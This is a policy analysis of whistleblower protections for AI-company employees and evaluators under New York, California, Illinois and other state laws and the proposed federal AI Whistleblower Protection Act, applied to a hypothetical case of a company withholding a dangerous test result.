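The exceptions for concealment and for supervisors who already know are well suited to cases where a company withholds evidence of risk. But the employee has to decide whether an exception applies, and could lose protection by deciding wrongly.

An employee has two years to sue and can have a jury decide the case. The court can order reinstatement, lost pay and "other remuneration", which might include equity, and can award punitive damages for wilful, malicious or wanton retaliation. These remedies are more explicit than California's. The burden of proof is less favourable to employees than California's, because an employer can defend itself by showing that it had other grounds for the dismissal, and doesn't need clear and convincing evidence. A court can also order an employee to pay the employer's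 legal fees if the claim had no basis in law or fact. Unlike SB 53, the section doesn't expressly prevent a company from enforcing a contract that forbids a report.

### The RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has no whistleblower section. Its sponsor, the legislator Alex Bores, originally proposed protection for AI developers' employees and contractors. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that an earlier amendment removed this protection, and that Bores thought the state's labour law already covered most or all of the same conduct.

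Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators change it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says that these amendments removed the whistleblower section. MultiState's account conflicts with this, but in both, the final law has no such section. The amending text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, preserves rights under other laws, so section 740 still applies.

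Bores's explanation is largely convincing, since section 740 protects reports of smaller dangers than SB 53 does and covers individual contractors. However, unlike California, New York will not require large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates.

When the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, New York employees will have more kinds of violation to report. Large frontier developers will have to summarise the results of their risk assessments when they release a model, as they must in California, and frontier developers must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and can write further rules. The office will be a natural place for employees to send reports, provided the state gives it staff who understand AI.

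### Laws in other states

Illinois enacted its own frontier AI law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It takes effect in January 2027 and will require independent safety audits, a requirement that California dropped. Like California's SB 53, it requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates and quarterly summaries, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says these requirements make its whistleblower protections stronger than California's. Illinois also gives covered employees access to the state attorney general's workplace hotline. Wilson Sonsini notes that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, whereas California's lets covered employees sue over retaliation. A dismissed worker in Illinois would therefore need to sue under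 another law.

Connecticut also passed a law in 2026 that forbids frontier developers from dismissing or penalising employees for reporting activity that poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law*. Legislators in Utah and Colorado have proposed similar protections. Congress could pass a federal law that overrides parts of any of these state laws.

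### The withheld test result in California and New York

Variant A assumed that no rule required the company to disclose the result. Under SB 53, that assumption is probably false if the company is a large frontier developer. The company had to summarise the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it released the model, and it left out an important result. It could argue that the test was not part of its official framework, but an employee would still have reasonable cause to suspect a breach.

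The next table shows who would be protected for reporting the result to a supervisor or the government if the company also had an office in New York and the evaluator were self-employed with no staff.

| Situation | Employee in California | Evaluator in California | Employee or evaluator in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A, large frontier developer | Yes, because the company has probably broken SB 53 | Probably not | Probably yes |
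| Variant A, smaller frontier developer | Only if responsible for safety risks | Probably not | Probably yes |
| Variant A, company below the computing threshold | Probably not | Probably not | Probably yes |
| Variant B, any of these companies | Yes, because the company has made a false statement | Probably not | Yes |

In variant A, a California employee of a smaller frontier developer would have to rely on the danger alone. Help with biological weapons is one of the risks that SB 53 lists, and an attack could easily harm more than 50 people. The company might argue that the model only repeats information that anyone can find. The employee could rebut this if the test compared people who used the model with people who had only the internet.

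In variant B, a frontier developer would have broken SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That ban would not apply to a company below the computing threshold, but the employee could still reasonably suspect the company of breaking the laws against deceiving customers, and section 1102.5 protects reports of that too.

In New York, the company would dispute whether the danger was specific enough, as it would under the federal standard from the *Chambers* case. The employee could probably go straight to a public body, because the managers know about the result and have decided to release the model anyway.

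Giving officials the full test record is riskier than describing it. The federal trade-secret immunity should cover a confidential disclosure to the attorney general if the employee suspects a breach of law, but not a report about danger alone. In variant A, SB 53 would prevent a smaller frontier developer from enforcing an NDA against a covered employee, but the company might still bring a federal trade-secret claim, which a state law can't block.

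The contracted evaluator gains little from California's laws unless a court treats them as an employee. If they work for a testing firm, section 1102.5 would bar the firm from firing them for reporting a suspected breach of the law, but the AI company could still cancel the firm's contract. In New York, a self-employed evaluator could sue the AI company directly, unless they have employees of their own.

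## Proposals for a federal AI whistleblower law, 2025 to 2026

No general federal law protects people at private AI companies who report dangers that are not illegal, and few state laws do. The main proposal to change this is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Charles Grassley introduced in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The House has its own version. In his announcement, which Capitol Releases reproduces, Grassley argued that too many AI workers feel unable to speak up when they see something wrong.

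### What people could report

The bill would forbid employers to retaliate against someone for reporting what they reasonably believe to be any of the following:

- **A security lapse.** This means a weakness that "could potentially allow" someone to steal or otherwise obtain an AI system at or near the state of the art. The bill calls it an "AI security vulnerability".
- **A breach of federal law.** The breach must be connected with developing, deploying or using AI.
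- **A neglected danger.** This means a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The bill's term "AI violation" covers both this and a breach of federal law.

An engineer could report that a leading model's weights are stored on a poorly protected server without having to show that a thief has noticed the weakness or that anyone would misuse the model.

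The bill's coverage of neglected dangers matters most for people who reveal withheld evidence of risk. Its standard for these dangers comes from the law on federal employees and, unlike California's SB 53, sets no minimum number of deaths or injuries. The bill also has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so a nurse who reports unsafe diagnostic software could qualify for protection, as could an engineer at OpenAI. It excludes common products that contain AI, such as word processors and map software. This exclusion could cause disputes because companies now build powerful assistants into ordinary programs.

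The bill would protect workers who report to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to deal with the problem, the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. It would not protect disclosures to the press or outside safety groups, so it probably would not have helped the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026.

It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, and binds anyone who pays them for their work. It also forbids retaliation, such as blacklisting, after someone has left.

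### Complaints, remedies and contracts

A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. The complaint would follow the procedure and two-step burden of proof in the airline law of 2000. If the department did not reach a final decision within 180 days, the worker could sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

The bill would let a worker sue up to six years after the retaliation, or three years after learning the important facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. But only someone who has already complained to the department can sue, and the bill sets no deadline for that complaint. The airline law's 90-day limit would therefore probably apply, and a worker who waited a year to complain could lose the claim.

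A worker who won would get their job back, double the lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. The department or court could add any other appropriate remedy. The bill does not mention punitive damages, and it provides no fines for employers or rewards for whistleblowers.

Workers could not waive these rights by contract, and an employer could not force them into arbitration before they sought a remedy. An NDA could not remove a worker's protection for reporting a danger to Congress, but a company could still enforce a non-disparagement clause against public criticism. If the bill had been law in 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo would probably still have had to choose between his OpenAI equity and his freedom to criticise the company in public.

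### Where the proposals stand

| Proposal | What it would give a whistleblower | Last confirmed stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792 and H.R. 3460) | Protection for reports of security lapses, federal breaches and neglected dangers | Sent to a Senate committee in May 2025 |
| Grassley and Coons amendment to the defence bill | Nearly identical protection | Proposed in June 2026; not confirmed as part of the negotiated bill |
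| Great American AI Act | Whistleblower protections within a wider law on frontier AI | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | A federal regulator that could act on a report | Proposals, not law, in early December 2026 |

The U.S. Senate referred the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill on military programmes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. The original bill already covers contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues wrote that the amendment improves on it by adding them.

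Congress has used a defence act to protect whistleblowers before. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), a paper proposing changes to the bill, notes that the defence act for fiscal year 2013 protected employees of federal contractors who report wrongdoing.

On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. Its announcement does not mention AI whistleblowers, so it is unclear from the announcement whether the text includes the amendment. According to the announcement, the text is based on the bill that the committee approved on 16 June and the one that the House passed on 22 July. Unless one of those versions already contained the amendment, the negotiators would have had to add it themselves. They did include much that has little to do with defence. The U.S. House of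 Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has divisions on water projects and forests, and another for "other matters". Congress still has to vote on the text.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) combines whistleblower protections with rules on transparency and independent verification. Sayidali and colleagues consider the AI Whistleblower Protection Act stronger. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes what appears to be the same draft. The draft would require companies to report incidents to federal regulators, and each violation could cost them up to $1 million a day. For three years it would also override state laws on developing AI models, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but preserve laws that apply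 to every industry.

A federal law that overrode state AI laws could leave some workers worse off. New York's section 740 and California's section 1102.5 apply to every industry, so they would probably remain in force. SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic danger applies only to frontier developers, so it is more likely to be overridden. If Congress did so without providing an equivalent, employees in California could again need to identify a breach of law to be protected when reporting a danger.

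The other three bills, whatever direct protection they offer whistleblowers, would help them indirectly by giving the government more power to act on their reports. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who report a danger that breaks no law, but it would not give anyone new power to deal with that danger.

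### Whether the company has failed to respond

Gitau and colleagues, writing for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (a research group), want Congress to pass the bill, preferably with changes. Their first change would delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". No other federal whistleblower law has this condition, and the bill does not define an appropriate response. A company could point to almost any measure it had taken and argue that the worker had no protection. Courts might need years to settle what the phrase means.

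They also argue that a worker would have to show both that a danger existed and that the response to it was inadequate. This somewhat overstates the burden, because the bill protects anyone who reasonably believes that a failure has occurred.

The condition is a more serious problem for someone who reports early. An engineer who finds an alarming result and tells a manager the same day cannot yet say that the company has failed to respond. Read literally, the bill would not protect this engineer, who gave the company its first chance to fix the problem, but would protect a colleague who complained a month later.

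One reason to keep some condition of this kind is that, without it, staff could send officials confidential details of every serious danger that a company was already handling well. Congress could address this concern by keeping the condition for reports to officials and dropping it for reports inside the company.

### Evaluators whom the company does not pay

The bill covers paid evaluators who work directly for an AI company. It does not protect the staff of outside testing organisations against the AI company, because the company does not pay them. Some of these organisations work under unpaid partnerships. Their researchers may still see that a company has published only its favourable results or released a model despite an alarming test result.

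Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone a company has given access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. Their proposal would also let organisations bring claims. The ban on retaliation would apply to any company that can influence an evaluator's work through a contract, whether or not it pays the evaluator.

A narrow definition of who is covered can leave whistleblowers unprotected, as happened under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In 2010 Grassley and another of the Act's drafters objected that the Department of Labor had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower complaints, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress extended the protections to subsidiaries' employees that year, and the Supreme Court later held in *Lawson* that they also cover contractors' employees.

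Companies could object that a test based on access would cover far more people than safety evaluators. A business customer trying an unreleased model under contract might qualify, for example. Companies also need to be able to cut off people who break the rules of access. The burden of proof partly meets this objection, because a company would win if it showed that it would have ended the access anyway. Congress could meet the rest by limiting the protection to people who test or audit a model.

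An unpaid evaluator would gain nothing from double back pay. An order restoring the evaluator's access would be more useful. The bill does not mention such an order, but the court could grant one under its power to award any appropriate remedy.

Sayidali and colleagues are also concerned that a company can suspend the accounts of academics and "red-teamers" (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) after an inconvenient finding. The proposed change would help those the company has invited under a written agreement, but would still leave researchers who test a public product on their own initiative without protection.

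### Breaches of state law

The bill protects reports about breaches of federal law, but most rules written for AI companies are state rules. Gitau and colleagues would also cover breaches of state AI laws and name state regulators and attorneys general as recipients of reports. The bill currently refers to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without requiring a federal one, so a state attorney general may already qualify.

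The amendment would partly duplicate existing protection. An employee in California who reports a breach of SB 53 already has a claim under section 1102.5, and a second claim in federal court would add legal costs and require federal judges to interpret state law. The bill would also already protect many reports about state safety rules, because a serious breach will often involve a neglected danger. But contractors in California mostly have no claim under section 1102.5, and only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois frontier law. The amendment would matter most for breaches that reveal no particular danger, such as failing to publish a safety framework on time. It seems worth making, mainly to protect contractors and to spare workers from having to guess whether a breach also counts as a danger.

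### Pressure on staff before they report

The bill stops a company from relying on an NDA against someone who has made a protected report, but it does little for a worker who stays silent because of the NDA. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, finding that sweeping NDAs discourage reports even when courts would not enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable.

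Gitau and colleagues propose a ban, modeled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, on any agreement that staff could reasonably understand as forbidding a protected report. Companies could comply cheaply by adding a clear exception to their contracts. Congress would also need to give an agency power to enforce the ban, as the SEC enforces its rule, because a worker who stayed silent has suffered no retaliation to sue over.

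Equity is a larger source of pressure. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Courts disagree about whether lost equity counts in these claims, and in *Shah v. Skillz* a California appeals court held that stock options are not wages. Gitau and colleagues would therefore have the law expressly include equity in double back pay. Sayidali and colleagues would also have it treat taking back equity as a form of retaliation.

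The wording could decide whether the remedy is adequate for the engineer in the earlier calculation, who would lose about $1.53 million if dismissed. Double back pay based on a year's salary would be $600,000. If the court also counted the $1 million in lost equity as back pay, the payment would be $2.6 million. An engineer with an even chance of winning could then expect $1.3 million, close to the full loss. Employers might call this a windfall for those who win, and a private company's shares would be difficult to value. Congress could limit any windfall by doubling only the salary and paying the equity once, but the same engineer could then expect to recover only about half of the loss.

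Many AI researchers also depend on an employer for their visa, so dismissal could force them to leave the country. Gitau and colleagues would treat it as retaliation if a company withdrew a worker's visa petition because of a report. A worker with credible documentary evidence of this would get permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending. Some people might file weak complaints to gain time, but requiring documents should exclude many of them.

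Two further proposals come from California law. Under the first, a court would presume retaliation if an employer acted against a worker within 90 days of a report, unless the employer proved otherwise. This would help workers whose managers leave no written evidence, though it might tempt someone who expects dismissal to make a report. Under the second, a court could protect the worker's position during the case if there was reasonable cause to suspect retaliation. This is probably the more valuable proposal, because it could keep an engineer's equity vesting through years of litigation.

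### Disclosures to the public

Gitau and colleagues would protect a disclosure to the public if earlier reports had brought no adequate action, if the danger was imminent and serious, or if using official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. These conditions resemble those in the EU Directive. Gitau and colleagues argue that such protection would burden companies less than detailed rules on managing risk, because a company could innovate freely while its staff could still raise the alarm.

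Federal employees already have a direct right to tell the public, although such a right has been described as unprecedented in the United States. Teresa Chambers, a federal police chief who had spoken to *The Washington Post*, won her job back in 2011.

The main objection to the proposal is that it could protect leaks of dangerous information. It excludes classified information, but dangerous test results at private companies are mostly unclassified. As drafted, it might protect someone who published a full record of how a model helped with a pathogen. The EU Directive grants immunity only for disclosures that a person reasonably believes are necessary to reveal a breach, and an American law should have a similar limit.

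The existing bill also carries some risk of leaks because it protects reports to any regulatory or law enforcement agency and to every member of Congress, and many of these offices have no secure way to store a test record. Naming a federal recipient with suitable staff would reduce that risk and help workers know where to go.

### Cost and breadth

Employers can fairly object that the bill covers almost every business that uses machine learning. An employee of a listed bank who reports securities fraud involving an AI trading system can already sue under Sarbanes-Oxley. Under the bill, the same employee could claim double the back pay. Lawyers would therefore have a reason to present ordinary complaints as complaints about AI, and the Department of Labor would have to handle them while losing whistleblower staff.

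Congress could limit this drawback by covering only breaches of federal laws that concern safety, security or false statements about an AI system. A threshold based on computing power would be worse, because it would exclude medical software and other small systems that can kill people.

The danger standard is also vague, but less so than its critics might fear, because courts have interpreted it for decades and can apply the three factors from *Chambers*. The Department of Labor would decide whether the worker had good grounds for believing a model was dangerous and whether the report contributed to the dismissal. It would not have to decide whether the model was really dangerous. It already handles such cases for airlines and nuclear plants.

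Gitau and colleagues also propose fines for retaliation of up to $10,000 for an individual and 1 percent of worldwide annual revenue for an organisation. A company with revenue of $5 billion could be fined $50 million for one violation. Under their proposal, individuals could also face up to a year in prison for deliberate retaliation, or up to five years if the victim had reported a substantial and specific danger.

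Research on workplace injuries supports financial penalties large enough to matter, but it provides little evidence about prison. Gitau and colleagues expect few prosecutions and rely on the threat of them as a deterrent. The criminal proposal could also make honest managers afraid to dismiss a poor worker who had once reported a danger. Large fines could achieve much of the same deterrence with less of that risk.

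### Rewards when there is no fine

Beri and Baker propose paying AI whistleblowers a share of penalties, as the SEC does. Someone who revealed a danger that broke no law would receive nothing, because the company would owe no penalty.

One solution is to create duties that carry fines. Under the penalties that Tech Policy Press describes, a company that hid an incident for 17 days could owe up to $17 million. The government would have to recover $16.6 million for the earlier engineer's expected award to match the expected loss, so the maximum fine would be just enough. The fine would help only if the company had broken the new duty and the government had set up a reward programme.

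The government could instead pay a fixed sum for a useful warning. This would reward people who report dangers that break no law, but it could also reward false reports, because payment would no longer depend on a successful case. An official would have to judge whether a warning about future harm was useful, perhaps years before anyone could know. It would be safer to base payment on something easier to check, such as whether the worker had identified a real test result that the company had withheld.

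Gitau and colleagues suggest accelerated vesting, which would give workers who suffer retaliation their unvested equity. This is closer to compensation than to the SEC's rewards, to which they compare it, because it depends on what the worker has lost rather than on what the government collects. It is therefore better suited to reports of dangers that break no law. It would offer nothing to a worker whose company took the report well, but that worker also has much less to lose.

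### The withheld test result under the bill

In variant A, the employee would probably be protected for reporting the result to a manager, an agency or a member of Congress. The managers know about the result and are selling the model anyway, so the employee can reasonably believe they have failed to respond appropriately. Protection would not depend on how much computing power the company had used or whether the employee worked on safety. The company's best defense would be that it had added strong safeguards. If the employee knew about them and had no reason to doubt them, a court might find it unreasonable to believe that the managers had failed to respond appropriately.

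In variant B, the employee could also report the published statement as a suspected breach of federal law against deceiving customers. The employee would then be protected even if the court accepted that the safeguards were adequate.

The contracted evaluator would have the same protection in both variants, because the AI company pays them directly. If the evaluator worked for a testing firm instead, the bill would stop the firm from punishing them, but the AI company could cancel the firm's contract unless Congress adopted the change that Gitau and colleagues propose.

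Giving officials the full test record would still be risky in variant A. The bill protects only a "lawful act". No contract could waive that protection, but the company could bring a trade-secret claim without relying on a contract. Federal immunity from such claims requires a suspected violation of law. The bill counts neglecting a danger as an "AI violation" but does not make it illegal, so a court might decide that the immunity did not apply. The employee and the evaluator would be safer describing the result and letting officials ask for the record. A congressional committee could subpoena the record, but a single member who received the report usually could not.
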